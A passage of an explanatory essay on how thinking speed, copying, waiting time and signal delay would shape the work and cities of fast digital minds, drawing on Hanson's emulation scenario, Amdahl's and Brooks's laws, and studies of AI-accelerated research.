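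### One mind at 1,000× or 1,000 copies?

At the invented prices above, one mind at 1,000× costs $100,001 an hour, and 1,000 copies at 1× cost $101,000 an hour. The computing costs the same either way. The extra $999 pays for the memory of the other 999 minds, and it could be smaller because new copies are nearly identical and could share some storage. Since the prices are so close, an owner can choose whichever option gets the work done sooner or better.

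For 1,000 unrelated contracts that each take an hour to review, 1,000 copies at human speed and one mind at 1,000× would both finish in an hour. Copies may be the better choice here, because the owner could use copies of several people, each suited to a different kind of contract, while a single fast mind would have to keep switching between subjects. The fast mind also ages sooner in calendar time. Hanson expects ems to become too inflexible to compete within a few subjective centuries, and at 1,000×, a 200-year career lasts 73 days.

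A 1,000-hour proof in which every step depends on the last takes the fast mind an hour and the copies 42 days.

Most large jobs combine work that must be done in order with work that can be divided. A hypothetical software project might need 100 hours of design, which one mind must do in order, and 900 hours of programming, which divides neatly into one-hour pieces. Someone who did not work on the design needs ten hours to learn it.

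| Arrangement | Wall-clock time | Subjective hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| One mind at 1,000× does everything | 1 hour | 1,000 |
| A designer at 1× hands over to 900 other workers at 1× | 111 hours | 10,000 |
| A designer at 1× splits into 900 copies at 1× | 101 hours | 1,000 |
| A designer at 1,000× splits into 900 copies at 1× | 1.1 hours | 1,000 |

With ordinary colleagues, explaining the design takes 9,000 hours, nine times as much work as the project itself. A single mind that holds the whole design doesn't have to explain it to anyone. This is why Hanson expects managers and programmers to run fast, and imagines very fast individuals or small teams spending their subjective lifetimes on a single piece of software.

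But digital minds, unlike people, could copy themselves. A designer who split into copies after finishing a design would not need to explain it, because every copy would remember it. Hanson's ems do most of their work through short-lived copies he calls "spurs". A spur does a task, often lasting about a subjective hour, and then retires or ends. He estimates that using spurs cuts costs by a factor of two or three, although it gives up the chance to learn from the task.

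Copies don't need to have explained to them what the original knew at the moment of the split, but they do need to share what they learn afterwards. If copy 412 finds a design flaw, it has to tell the others, and they have to work out how the flaw affects their own pieces. The more often this happens, the greater the advantage of a single fast mind. The approach in the last row of the table therefore suits projects with a difficult beginning and a routine end. A project full of surprises is better left to one mind throughout, if it is short enough for that mind to finish.

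Deadlines can also justify paying for speeds above the cheap range. A team trying to stop a cyberattack might pay five times as much per operation to run reversible processors at ten times their cheapest speed, because an answer that arrives ten times later could be worthless, but this would be a waste of money for a firm designing next year's product. Hanson also expects firms to use faster ems when rivals are racing to finish the same project, and in negotiations, where each side gains by thinking further ahead than the other.

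Even if speed costs little extra below the top cheap speed, Hanson doesn't expect all ems to run at a million times human speed. His main reason is that fast minds must live close together to talk without noticeable delays, and space near the centre of a city is expensive.

### What an emulation would cost to run today

Real hardware fits Hanson's formula much less well than the invented prices do. At $2 an hour each, the 20,000 H100s for one human emulation would cost $40,000 an hour, though a plausible range of 10,000 to 40,000 GPUs gives $20,000 to $80,000. An hour of the emulation's thinking therefore costs about $40,000 at human speed and $8,000 at 5×, the most this design could manage. A senior professional costs around $200 an hour, which is 40 to 200 times less.

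The comparison with other AI is far worse for the emulation. A memo that takes a person three hours would take the emulation 36 minutes at 5× and cost $24,000. A language model priced at $10 to $30 per million tokens could write the same memo for a dollar or less, even with 30,000 tokens of reasoning.

These figures nearly reverse Hanson's model. The emulation needs 20,000 GPUs because its synapses would not fit into the memory of fewer, and that many GPUs have enough computing power to run it at 5× human speed. The owner pays $40,000 an hour whether the mind runs at 5×, 1× or a tenth of human speed, so a slower mind costs much more per subjective hour. In the formula, m is $40,000 and c is close to zero until the mind reaches 5×. Beyond that, extra speed is very expensive because adding GPUs hardly helps.

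An owner could bring the costs closer to Hanson's picture by storing the mind on disks and loading it onto the GPUs only when it was due to think. Loading would take about 80 seconds at one gigabyte a second for each GPU. Five emulations could then take turns on the same machine, each running at 5× for nearly a fifth of the time and averaging a little under human speed. Cloud storage for 1.6 million gigabytes costs about $44 an hour, while computing costs $8,000 per subjective hour, which gives a base speed of roughly 1/180 of human speed. That is still more than 5,000 times faster than the top of Hanson's range, so his very slow minds would require much cheaper storage relative to computing.

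Language models also depart from Hanson's formula, which gives each mind its own memory cost, m. Many conversations can share one set of weights, so the owner pays most of that cost only once. In the earlier example of two H100s, a sole user gets text twice as fast as each of 70 users sharing the machine, but each token costs 35 times as much. Emulations of different people couldn't share memory like this, and copies of one person could share it only until they learned different things.

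A cheaper emulation is possible in principle. By one estimate, matching the brain's abilities without copying its biology takes about a thousand trillion operations a second, hundreds of times fewer than the detailed emulation needs. Engineers might get part of the way there by "distilling" the emulation, which means training a smaller neural network to imitate it. If this cut the cost a thousandfold, an hour of thinking at human speed would cost $40, well below the professional's $200.

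The small network might not still be the same person. It would have plenty of data if it could learn from the spikes in each region of the emulated brain, but very little if it could learn only from what the emulation said and did, much like the program trained on a diary. Imitating someone's next few seconds of behaviour would probably be easier than imitating how their beliefs and memories change over years. To collect examples of those slower changes, engineers might have to run the full emulation for years of subjective time. At 5×, each subjective year takes 73 days and costs about $70 million.

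## How much sooner would a fast worker or team finish real work?

A worker who thinks a thousand times faster finishes a project a thousand times sooner only if the project is all thinking. Most projects also involve waiting for something, such as a program to run, a delivery to arrive or a patient to recover. In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out a similar limit on computers with many processors, which speed up only part of a program. The formula based on this argument, Amdahl's law, works for fast minds too:

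overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the project's time that a worker at human speed spends thinking, and s is the speedup of that thinking. The rest of the project, 1 − p, takes as long as before.

| Share spent thinking | Thinking at 10× | Thinking at 1,000× | Thinking at 1,000,000× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8× | 2× | 2× |
| 90% | 5.3× | 9.9× | 10× |
| 99% | 9.2× | 91× | 100× |
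| 99.9% | 9.9× | 500× | 999× |

Suppose a project takes 100 days, 90 of them spent thinking and 10 waiting. A mind running at 1,000× does the thinking in about two hours and finishes the project in just over ten days. A mind at 1,000,000× does the thinking in about eight seconds and still needs ten days. Going from 1,000× to 1,000,000× makes a project noticeably shorter only if it involves almost no waiting.

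### A theorem, a program and a drug trial

Jobs differ enormously in how much waiting they involve. These figures are invented, but the contrast between them is realistic:

| Job | Thinking | Everything else | Total at human speed | Total at 1,000× | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | 1,000 hours | 1 hour of computer checking | 1,001 hours | 2 hours | 500× |
| Writing software | 900 hours | 100 hours of builds, tests and user trials | 1,000 hours | 101 hours | 9.9× |
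| Running a drug trial | 6 months | 24 months of recruiting patients, 18 of treating and following them | 48 months | 42 months | 1.1× |

The mathematician gains most, even though one hour of checking takes up half of the new total. The software speedup could be much higher for a program that a computer can test automatically, and much lower for one that people must use for a month to know whether they like it. In the drug trial, a fast mind could design the study and analyse the results in a few hours, but the part involving patients would still take 42 months.

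Current AI systems face the same limit. In the programming demonstration on Cerebras chips, the time to write the program fell from about 30 seconds to 1.5. If the program then needed a minute of testing, the whole job would take 61.5 seconds instead of 90, so writing the program 20 times faster would save about a third of the total time.

### A gigahertz computer at kilohertz pace

A fast programmer would also be held back by computers, which don't speed up along with the mind. The 2011 plan for a memristor cortex, meant to think a million times faster than a person, included a description of what such a mind would experience. One subjective second would last a microsecond, in which a 1-gigahertz computer completes only 1,000 cycles, so the computer would seem to run at 1 kilohertz. The mind's room would be dark because no graphics processor can draw 60 million frames a second, and a fast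 internet connection would feel like a dial-up modem from the early 1990s.

Other everyday delays would stretch in proportion:

| Delay | Wall-clock time | Subjective time at 1,000× | Subjective time at 1,000,000× |
|---|---|---|---|
| A web page loads | 1 second | 17 minutes | 12 days |
| A small program compiles | 30 seconds | 8 hours | 11 months |
| A set of software tests runs | 10 minutes | 7 days | 19 years |
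| A colleague replies the next day | 24 hours | 2.7 years | 2,700 years |

The plan's author concluded that the mind would do better to use its computer as a typewriter. It could read widely, and writing at a leisurely one book per subjective year, it would finish a book about every 30 seconds of real time. A fast mind would therefore do well to choose work that depends little on slower machines, and it might excel at writing long before it became productive at engineering.

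Readers of the plan objected, reasonably, that a factory able to build the massively parallel hardware for such a mind could also build massively parallel computers. Each processor would still seem slow to the programmer, who could keep hundreds of them busy by writing one component while others compiled. That would help with a large program with many parts, but much less with a single hard bug, because each attempted fix depends on the result of the last test.

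The problem is also much milder at lower speeds. At 1,000×, a 2-gigahertz processor would seem to run at 2 megahertz, about as fast as an early-1980s home computer, and people wrote plenty of useful software on those. Even the 1-kilohertz machine would be better at arithmetic than the mind.

### A year in a day

In *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, Gwern uses a room from the Japanese cartoon *Dragon Ball Z* to consider how useful speed would be. The room's door opens once a day, and a year passes inside between openings, a speedup of 365×. Nothing, including messages, can go in or out during that year.

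People who used the chamber would gain surprisingly little. A researcher whose hard drive failed in the first week would have to wait a year for a new one. Someone reviewing other people's studies often has to ask the researchers for missing numbers, which would be impossible from inside the chamber. A person working alone can also spend months on a mistake that a colleague would have spotted quickly. Working in a group would help, but members can also persuade each other of bad ideas.

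Ageing is a further drawback, because the chamber fits more of a person's life into less calendar time without making that life longer. A student could come out after a few weeks with a dozen doctorates, but would be middle-aged and would have spent the best years of adulthood in what amounts to a prison cell.

Gwern does identify some potential customers, such as a hedge fund that could send in its analysts with a copy of the necessary data and beat its competitors to a discovery. A phone company could likewise fix a year's worth of software bugs overnight, but it would still need to test the new software on real phones, so the team would soon have to wait for the outside world again.

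Some of the chamber's best uses would not be available to a digital mind. Because time passes faster for everything inside the chamber, a merchant could age wine there, and an engineer could find out in 28 years whether a clock would last 10,000. A computer speeds up only the mind it runs, so wine and laboratory mice would still age at their usual pace.

In most other respects, a digital mind is better off than the people in the chamber. It can send an email and get an answer, although at 365× a one-second page load feels like six minutes. It can study for a dozen doctorates without growing old, and it can use the outside world's power stations and factories instead of packing a year's supplies. When it has to wait, it can switch to another project or slow itself down until the answer comes. Gwern suspects that people who dismiss the value of speed are picturing a mind locked in the chamber.

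Switching between projects raises a fast mind's total output but doesn't finish any single project sooner. If a mind runs at 1,000× on projects that would be 90% thinking and 10% waiting at human speed, it spends less than 1% of each project's time thinking, so it would need about 112 similar projects to stay busy. Its total output would then be close to 1,000 times a person's, but each project would still finish only 9.9 times sooner. The mind would also have to keep track of all 112 projects, and its owner would have to find that many worth doing.

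### Ten fast minds or a thousand people?

In 1975 the software engineer Fred Brooks observed that adding people to a late software project makes it later, a rule now known as Brooks's law. Besides the cost of explaining the work to newcomers, the number of pairs who might need to talk grows much faster than the team:

possible pairs = n(n − 1) ÷ 2

Ten people form 45 pairs and a thousand people form 499,500. A comparison of ten minds at 100× with a thousand people at ordinary speed shows how much time the extra pairs can take up. Both teams supply 1,000 hours of labour per wall-clock hour. In this example, each team has 100,000 hours of work that divides evenly among its members, and every pair who work together must spend one hour talking.

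| Team | Pairs who talk | Average hours of talk per member | Wall-clock time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people, everyone talking to everyone | 499,500 | 999 | 1,099 hours |
| 1,000 people in 100 groups of ten, with the group leaders talking to one another | 9,450 | 19 | 119 hours |
| 10 minds at 100× | 45 | 9 | 100 hours |

The fast team finishes eleven times sooner than the disorganised thousand, but only about 16% sooner than the organised thousand. Brooks's formula counts possible conversations, and sensible managers prevent most of them, although information then spreads more slowly between groups.

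Serial work gives the fast team a much larger advantage. If 500 of those 100,000 hours have to be done in sequence, they take the thousand people at least 500 hours and a mind at 100× only five. But the large team would be better at surveying a thousand villages, because ten minds in a data centre can't visit people in person.

A thousand people also know more than ten. The fast minds could make up some of the difference by studying, since a subjective year at 100× takes less than four days. They would find it harder to replace the variety of a thousand people who grew up in different places and make different mistakes. Gwern's warning about small, isolated groups also applies to a fast team, particularly if its members find everyone else too slow to consult.

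### What if the workers had a week, or fifty years?

Greenblatt and Lifland (2025), in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, ask how much sooner a company would make progress if its researchers became faster, more numerous and better all at once. They imagine three AI companies that use the same total amount of computing, 10 million years of work by a single H100 chip, but have very different staff:

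| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do the research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | The median at a leading AI company | A normal mixture for such a company | The level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers work 50 times faster than people, so they do 50 years' work in one year. The figure includes a factor of three for working around the clock, so only part of the speedup comes from faster thinking.

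Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve far less in its week than NormalCorp does in its year, and Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's work in a tenth of the year or less. If losing so much time, staff and talent makes progress at least ten times slower, then gaining as much should make it at least ten times faster. Greenblatt's best guess is that AutomatedCorp would progress about 20 times faster than NormalCorp. Anyone who thinks AutomatedCorp would gain only a little has to explain why human researchers happen to be at the level where a large loss of these resources would slow progress greatly but an equally large gain would barely help.

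Even 20× is well short of 50×, although AutomatedCorp also has 50 times as many workers, all of them excellent. Its lack of extra computing power holds it back, because its researchers have to share the same experiments.

Critics doubt that the two jumps are mirror images. Greenblatt and Lifland discuss a wheat farmer who would lose most of the crop with 100 times less water but gain hardly anything with 100 times more. They don't think this applies to AI research, because the field's computing grew more than ten-million-fold in about twelve years and the extra kept being useful. One commenter answers that it grew gradually, which gave researchers time to adapt. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for each researcher and no established way of using them. A SlowCorp that had developed under those conditions would have automated much more of its work, so the original comparison probably overstates the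 disadvantage of slow workers, which weakens the inference to fast ones.

Another objection is that ideas that work in small AI models often fail in large ones. Researchers may therefore need tests close to full size, and AutomatedCorp can't run any more of those. One critic doubts that researchers could have developed today's reasoning models by experimenting on something as small as GPT-2, a language model from 2019. One reply in the discussion is that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller final model and run many tests near that size. It would give up some performance at first, perhaps four years' worth of improvements in method, but that might be worthwhile if those improvements then came many times faster.

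Large numbers of AI researchers might also duplicate one another's work. One commenter worries that 1,000 research groups could produce the same 20 insights 50 times over, and thinks 10× is more likely than 20×. Under a pessimistic rule of thumb, in which useful output grows with the number of workers raised to the power 0.4, a 50-fold increase in staff would be equivalent to only about a fivefold increase in speed. This problem comes from adding researchers, so it doesn't reduce the benefit of making each one faster.

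The comparison is useful for exposing people's assumptions, but its 10× and 20× are guesses about imaginary companies. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula of Greenblatt's that makes the trade-off explicit:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing^0.45

With computing held fixed, 1,000 times more labour makes progress about 45 times faster, and a million times more makes it about 2,000 times faster. Under Amdahl's law, a project that was 90% thinking could go at most 10 times faster. Amdahl's law gives a smaller speedup because it treats the waiting as fixed, while the formula used here assumes that researchers can always make up for scarce experiments by thinking harder. That assumption probably overstates the speedup at the extremes, because some experiments are always needed.

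METR assessed how much AI had accelerated research at Anthropic, and *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that overall progress in capabilities doubled between October 2025 and October 2026. Staff had informally estimated a twelvefold gain in their own productivity. By the formula above, twelve times the labour with the same computing power should have given nearly 4× the progress, so either the staff overestimated their productivity or the formula overestimates the gain. O'Shei's explanation is that researchers can now write and debug an experiment in hours instead of days, but then have to wait for time on the machines.

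The computing may also have contributed to the doubling. METR credits AI with 80% of the acceleration. But Tadepalli argues that the company had good reason to buy more computing as its researchers sped up, and that accounting for this brings AI's share below half.

### What holds up science now

Scientists outside AI companies describe a similar pattern. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They put most of that time back into research. But many reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, because AI had sped up some of their work but not the physical experiments and checks that came next.

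According to Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, about 44% of respondents in a survey of scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research in the past two years, and 41% said their backlog of hypotheses had grown (some presumably gave both answers). The time savings are also smaller than they look, because 46% of the scientists who saved time spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output. The survey recruited through online panels, so it may include too many keen AI users, and all the figures rely on scientists' own impressions.

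The time needed to check a result depends on the field. A computer can quickly check a mathematical proof against formal rules, but a biologist has to make a predicted protein and test it in living cells to find out whether it does its job. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who builds automated research systems, told Hall that laboratory robots can mostly handle certain chemistry experiments, but that anything involving animals is much harder.

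Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a randomised trial of social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents. Researchers gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of free access to one. This group used AI more than the control group did for cleaning data (34% against 25%) and for checking that their results held up (39% against 28%). After six months they had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group, but had not submitted or posted more papers.

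Amdahl's law predicts this result when a tool speeds up the early stages of a job but not the later ones. There are other possible explanations. Six months is a short time to finish a paper, so the extra projects may still lead to publications, and people who had resisted using coding agents may have been slow to learn to use them well.

Even a much larger speedup would leave a substantial part of research time unchanged. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) classified 207,000 research sessions with its Claude models and compared them with how scientists spend their time. Gathering data takes up 28.6% of research time, according to a Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026). If AI made everything except data gathering instantaneous, research would go only 3.5 times faster. The share varies widely by field, since a statistician may download a dataset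 in seconds while a field biologist has to wait for spring. In the study's most optimistic scenario, in which AI takes over every step that isn't physical, output in statistics and computer science rises 15- or 16-fold.

### Does learning have to happen in the real world?

A fast mind might also have to wait for experience. *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (Cotra and Narayanan, 2025) discusses whether the outside world limits how quickly AI can improve. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks it does. An AI that books travel or drives a car has to learn from unusual cases, and many of these turn up only when real customers use it. The failures take time to accumulate, and people are reluctant to use a system that is still learning, especially when a mistake is expensive, as booking the wrong flight is compared with writing a poor research summary.

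Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, replies that an AI could do much of its learning in faster settings, such as games, programming and simulated offices, then apply what it has learned elsewhere. She suggests that after 10 million attempts at video games, it might need only 10,000 examples of real legal work instead of 10 million. If each example takes a fixed amount of real time to collect, this would cut the collection time by a factor of 1,000.

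Cotra and Narayanan disagree about how well this transfer would work, but they agree on what would settle it. Narayanan says that convincing simulations, or skills that carry over from games to open-ended tasks, would be evidence against the speed limit. The best test would be whether an AI could learn a practical skill, such as planning a wedding or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client, almost entirely in a laboratory. Since their conversation in April 2025, language models have learned to carry out much longer tasks with little supervision. That somewhat favours Cotra, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from simulated practice and how much from millions of real users.

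Even if Narayanan is right, the delay applies once per skill rather than once per worker. After one digital mind has spent a year learning how a hospital works in practice, its owner can copy it.

### Redesigning the work

Amdahl's law gives the speedup for a fixed project, but a fast worker would change the project. If a project was 90% thinking and a mind did that thinking 1,000× faster, waiting would take up 99% of the remaining time. Making the mind another thousand times faster would speed up the project by less than 1%, while halving the waiting would nearly double the overall speedup, from 9.9× to about 20×. The owner and the mind would therefore put their money and ingenuity into reducing the waiting. Ordinary firms already do something like this. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies said that their most valuable uses of AI often involved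 reorganising jobs and workplaces around it.

Running tests in parallel can shorten the wait. Suppose a chemist wants to find the temperature at which a compound breaks down, to the nearest of 1,024 settings, and each test takes a week. With one oven, the chemist can test the middle of the remaining range each time and finish in ten weeks. With 31 ovens, the chemist can divide the range into 32 parts in the first week and find the exact setting in the second. With 1,023 ovens, one week is enough. The returns diminish as ovens are added, since saving the first eight weeks takes 52 extra tests and saving one more takes another 961.

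A fast mind can also choose its experiments more carefully. At 1,000×, a subjective year of planning delays the next experiment by less than nine hours. If that planning raised the chance of success from one in ten to one in two, the average number of attempts would fall from ten to two, and the project would finish in about a fifth of the time, even though each experiment took as long as before. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) describes a modest version of this, in which AI compares a new hypothesis with far more past results than any person could read to improve the design of the next test. While a test ran, a fast mind could plan for each possible result, so that the next experiment could start at once.

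It is unclear how much careful planning can help. One participant in the slow-corporation debate suspects that extra thinking between experiments stops helping quite soon, partly because researchers develop their judgement by running experiments. After a subjective month, the planner may have learned all they can from the existing data, and the other eleven months would add very little.

Simulation can replace laboratory work entirely where the underlying science is well understood. An engineer can test a thousand bridge designs on a computer because we know how steel behaves. Nobody can yet simulate a new drug's effects on a whole human body, and the data needed to build such a model would have to come from slow experiments. A fast mind's simulations would also face the kilohertz problem, since they would run on computers that hadn't sped up.

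Redesigning the drug trial could save more time than faster thinking alone, but only up to a point. Of the trial's 48 months, thinking takes 6, recruitment 24, and treatment and follow-up 18. Speeding up the thinking a millionfold leaves 42 months. If the organisers also recruited patients at ten times as many hospitals, recruitment might take 2.4 months, and the whole trial just over 20. Treatment and follow-up would still take 18 months, because adding patients doesn't make any of them respond sooner. The organisers could stop earlier if a blood test at three months reliably predicted who would be well at 18, but someone would first have to check this by testing a group of patients and following them for the full 18 months.

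## How would distance and delay shape a society of fast minds?

A fast mind would have to wait for experiments, deliveries and replies from other minds. Better planning can shorten many of these delays, but a message can't travel faster than light. To a mind running at 1,000× human speed, a delay that hardly anyone would notice on a telephone call would feel like more than two minutes.

### How far apart can fast minds talk?

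Hanson expects ems to meet comfortably in virtual reality when the signal delay between them is shorter than their reaction time. For a mind at human speed, take that to be 0.1 second. Light covers about 30,000 kilometres in that time, and the signal has to go out and back, so the two minds can be 15,000 kilometres apart. A mind with a speedup of s gets through 0.1 subjective seconds in 0.1/s wall-clock seconds, which shrinks the distance in proportion:

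greatest distance = (speed of light × 0.1 second) ÷ 2s ≈ 15,000 km ÷ s

The last column below is the subjective wait for a reply from the far side of the Earth, 20,000 kilometres away over the surface, if the signal travels at the speed of light:

| Speedup | Greatest distance for natural conversation | Wait for a reply from the far side of the Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 15,000 km | 0.13 seconds |
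| 10× | 1,500 km | 1.3 seconds |
| 100× | 150 km | 13 seconds |
| 1,000× | 15 km | 2.2 minutes |
| 10,000× | 1.5 km | 22 minutes |
| 1,000,000× | 15 m | 37 hours |

These ranges are best cases. Light travels through glass fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so the range at 1,000× is nearer 10 kilometres than 15, and the formula allows no time for composing a reply. On the other hand, the 0.1-second limit comes from human brains. People tolerate longer delays on bad phone lines, and engineers might design a brain-like AI that didn't mind pauses at all, though its messages would take just as long to arrive.

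Distance would make live conversation difficult long before it prevented minds from exchanging messages. At 1,000×, minds on opposite sides of the planet could exchange messages about as quickly as two people texting. At 1,000,000×, the exchange would be closer to sending letters by post, and even two minds at opposite ends of a 100-metre hall would experience a wait of two-thirds of a second for each reply.

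### Cities of computers

The distance limit leads to cities only if fast minds have good reasons to talk to many others. Hanson argues from urban economics that people and firms gain from being close together, and that traffic congestion is one of the main limits on city growth. Ems who meet in virtual reality don't have to travel, so their cities could become much larger. The *Introduction* to *The Age of Em* describes billions or even trillions of ems, most of them in a few tall, hot cities. Racks of computers fill about half of each city's volume, and pipes for cooling and transport fill the rest. Faster ems tend to live near the centre, although Hanson puts some of the very fastest at the edges, presumably because they have so few neighbours within range anyway.

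Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, doubts that ems would need bigger cities. In *Hanson's Predictions*, he says that telecommuting hasn't done much to enlarge cities so far, and asks whether a virtual being would have much social reason to live near others. Hanson replies in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* that virtual meetings are a nearly perfect substitute for meeting in person, but only at close distances, because fast ems would notice the delay across a city. He adds that perhaps 20% of ems would do physical work.

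Hanson's position is more convincing than Caplan's at 1,000×, where moving 100 kilometres out of town would add two-thirds of a subjective second to every reply. Caplan's doubt is much more convincing at 10×, because a mind at that speed could talk naturally with anyone within 1,500 kilometres and so could live wherever land and electricity were cheap.

### Why about 1,000×?

According to the book's *Variations* chapter, the first ems run near human speed, but most soon move to a common speed within a factor of four of 1,000× human speed. Ems can converse naturally across 60 kilometres at the bottom of that range (250×), but across less than 4 kilometres at the top (4,000×). A typical em can therefore talk to anyone in a large city. Hanson expects speeds to fall slowly as cities grow, because signals take longer to cross them.

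City size explains why ems wouldn't want to go much faster, but not why they wouldn't go slower. Hanson's reason is that skills go out of date. Ems slower than 1,000× would see their jobs change before their careers ended, whereas those at the typical speed would need little retraining in a century of subjective work. To see where the figure could come from, suppose workers want the economy to double no more than once during their careers:

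minimum speedup = length of career in subjective years ÷ economic doubling time in years

Hanson assumes that the em economy doubles every month, so fitting a 100-year career into one doubling requires a speed of 1,200×, close to the typical em speed. But Caplan, in a short assessment on Econlib (2016), insists that the world economy will never double in a year. If Caplan is right, 100× would be enough. At today's doubling time of about 15 years, 7× would be enough. The lower end of Hanson's range therefore depends on an uncertain growth forecast.

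### Why not run everyone at the top speed?

Readers have asked why most ems would stop at 1,000× when, under Hanson's cost model, they could think just as cheaply at much higher speeds. Hanson attributes this limit to the price of central space.

The number of minds within conversational range falls quickly as speed rises. Doubling everyone's speed halves the range, which cuts the area within it to a quarter. Each mind also needs about twice as much hardware, so only an eighth as many fit in range. Going from 1,000× to 1,000,000× therefore cuts the number a billionfold. If a mind could talk to a trillion others at 1,000×, it could talk to only about a thousand at 1,000,000×. This assumes a flat city with hardware packed equally densely at every speed. Denser hardware would fit more minds within range.

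A thousand colleagues may be plenty, however. One reader suggested that ems could run very fast and slow down only to talk to somebody far away. Hanson answered that each task requires talking to particular people, and that most tasks need doing at a particular time, with little reward for finishing much sooner.

That second point holds even in an economy that doubles every month. At 1,000×, a subjective month of work takes 43 minutes. The economy would grow by less than 0.1% in that time, so finishing the work almost instantly would add less than 0.1% to its value. But a ten-year project would take nearly four days, during which the economy would grow by about 9%, and Hanson does expect higher speeds for long projects. For most other work, the case for 1,000× over, say, 10,000× depends on the price of land and on how widely each worker's contacts are scattered, and nobody can estimate either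 with much confidence.

### Fast bosses

Minds that often talk to one another would benefit from running at the same speed, so Hanson expects most to settle on a few standard speeds, each about eight times faster than the last. After 1,000×, the next two would be 8,000×, with a conversational range of 1.9 kilometres, and 64,000×, with a range of about 230 metres. The pressure to share standard speeds would apply to any society of minds with adjustable speeds, but the ratio of eight is a much more tentative guess.

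Managers would run faster than the people they manage. Hanson gives the example of a company of 256 workers in teams of four, each team with its own boss. In an ordinary hierarchy, those 64 bosses report to 16 managers, who report to four vice-presidents, who report to one chief executive. A single manager running at 21 times the workers' speed could replace all 21 people above the team bosses. That manager would know what every team was doing, and information would no longer get lost between layers.

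Critics pointed out that the same company could employ 16 workers, four team bosses and a chief executive, all at 16 times the original speed. It would do as much work in the same time, with far fewer minds to store and coordinate. This is a good objection when the workers are interchangeable. The larger, slower workforce makes more sense if the company needs 256 different specialists, for example to translate a book into 256 languages, or if its workers spend most of their time dealing with customers or machines that can't speed up.

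If a boss running at 8,000× real time meets with a worker running at 1,000×, a meeting that lasts an hour for the worker lasts eight hours for the boss. It is better for the worker to speed up to 8,000× for the meeting. Both then spend one subjective hour, at little extra cost to the company, and the worker's colleagues at 1,000× experience only seven and a half minutes.

Speeding up for a meeting has two practical difficulties. Loading a human emulation onto today's chips would take about 80 seconds by the earlier estimate, or 22 subjective hours at 1,000×, so the worker's own machine would need spare processors that it could switch on at once. The distance limit for 8,000× would also apply, so workers who could otherwise chat across the whole city would have to be within 1.9 kilometres of their boss, which gives teams a reason to cluster around their managers.

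Hanson expects speed to become a mark of class. Faster ems would tend to be bosses, own more, live at better addresses and hear the news first. The ems nearest the middle of a meeting might also seem more powerful, because they would have the shortest delays. Temporary changes of speed probably wouldn't change anyone's status, just as a city resident doesn't lose status on a trip to the country.

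Alexander (2016), in *Book Review*, imagines what a difference in speed could do to a couple. One partner's new job runs at 10,000×, while the other's runs at 100× and the employer won't pay for more. A three-hour evening for the slower partner lasts more than 12 days for the faster one. The faster partner rents a high-speed copy of the slower one for company, but this helps only the faster partner, since the slower original remembers none of the time the copy spends with them.

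### Small bodies and local factories

Most ems in Hanson's scenario have no physical body, but those who do need one that matches their speed. Arms and legs have a natural pace at which they swing and spring back, and smaller ones move faster. If engineers shrink a limb to a thousandth of its length and keep the same materials, it vibrates about 1,000 times as fast. A mind at 1,000× would find a human-sized robot hopelessly sluggish and would be more at home in one about 1.7 millimetres tall. (Hanson rounds this to one millimetre in one place and two in another.)

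At that size, falling over would take about 19 subjective seconds instead of 0.6, so gravity would seem weak. Wind would seem strong, because a tiny body has very little weight for its surface area. The computer running the mind would almost certainly be too big to fit inside the body, so the em would have to control its body by radio and keep it within a few kilometres of the computer.

Larger vehicles would not speed up at all. A truck that takes half an hour to cross a city would take three subjective weeks at 1,000×, and a two-week sea voyage would take 38 subjective years. Alexander calculates that even a one-hour hypersonic flight from New York to Los Angeles would last 40 subjective days. Passengers could have themselves paused on the way, but they would still miss 40 days at home. Sending the 1.6 million gigabytes estimated earlier for a human emulation would also take time, about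 27 minutes at 1,000 gigabytes a second, or 18 subjective days. It would usually be easier to stay put and accept a two-minute delay in conversation.

Hanson concludes that ems would make most goods close to where they used them and would do little space travel. A seven-month trip to Mars would last almost 600 subjective years. A long subjective delay doesn't by itself make transport expensive, since a patient buyer can order early. Transport is expensive in Hanson's scenario because the economy grows so fast. If capital doubles every month, goods that spend two weeks at sea have to sell for about 41% more to match what the money could have earned at home. At today's growth rate, the same delay adds about 0.2%. Fast minds in a slowly growing economy could therefore keep using container ships.

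### Contracts, courts and retirement

Contracts between minds at different speeds would have to specify whose clock they used. A mind at 1,000× would have 82 subjective years to pay an invoice due in 30 days. If investments doubled every month, an investor at 1,000× would wait 83 subjective years for each doubling, a return of less than 1% per subjective year, while an investor at 125× would wait about ten. Slower minds would earn much more per subjective year of waiting, which fits Hanson's suggestion that people might trust a few slow ems to manage money for the long term.

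Courts would also have to speed up. A case that takes a year today would feel like 1,000 years to a litigant running at 1,000×, but judges and lawyers running at the same speed could finish it in about nine hours. Hanson thinks some legal work would become easier. A court could question an archived copy of a defendant's mind from just before the event to find out what the defendant knew or intended. A copy of a police officer could search private records, report only whether it had found a crime, and then be deleted so that nobody would remember what else it saw.

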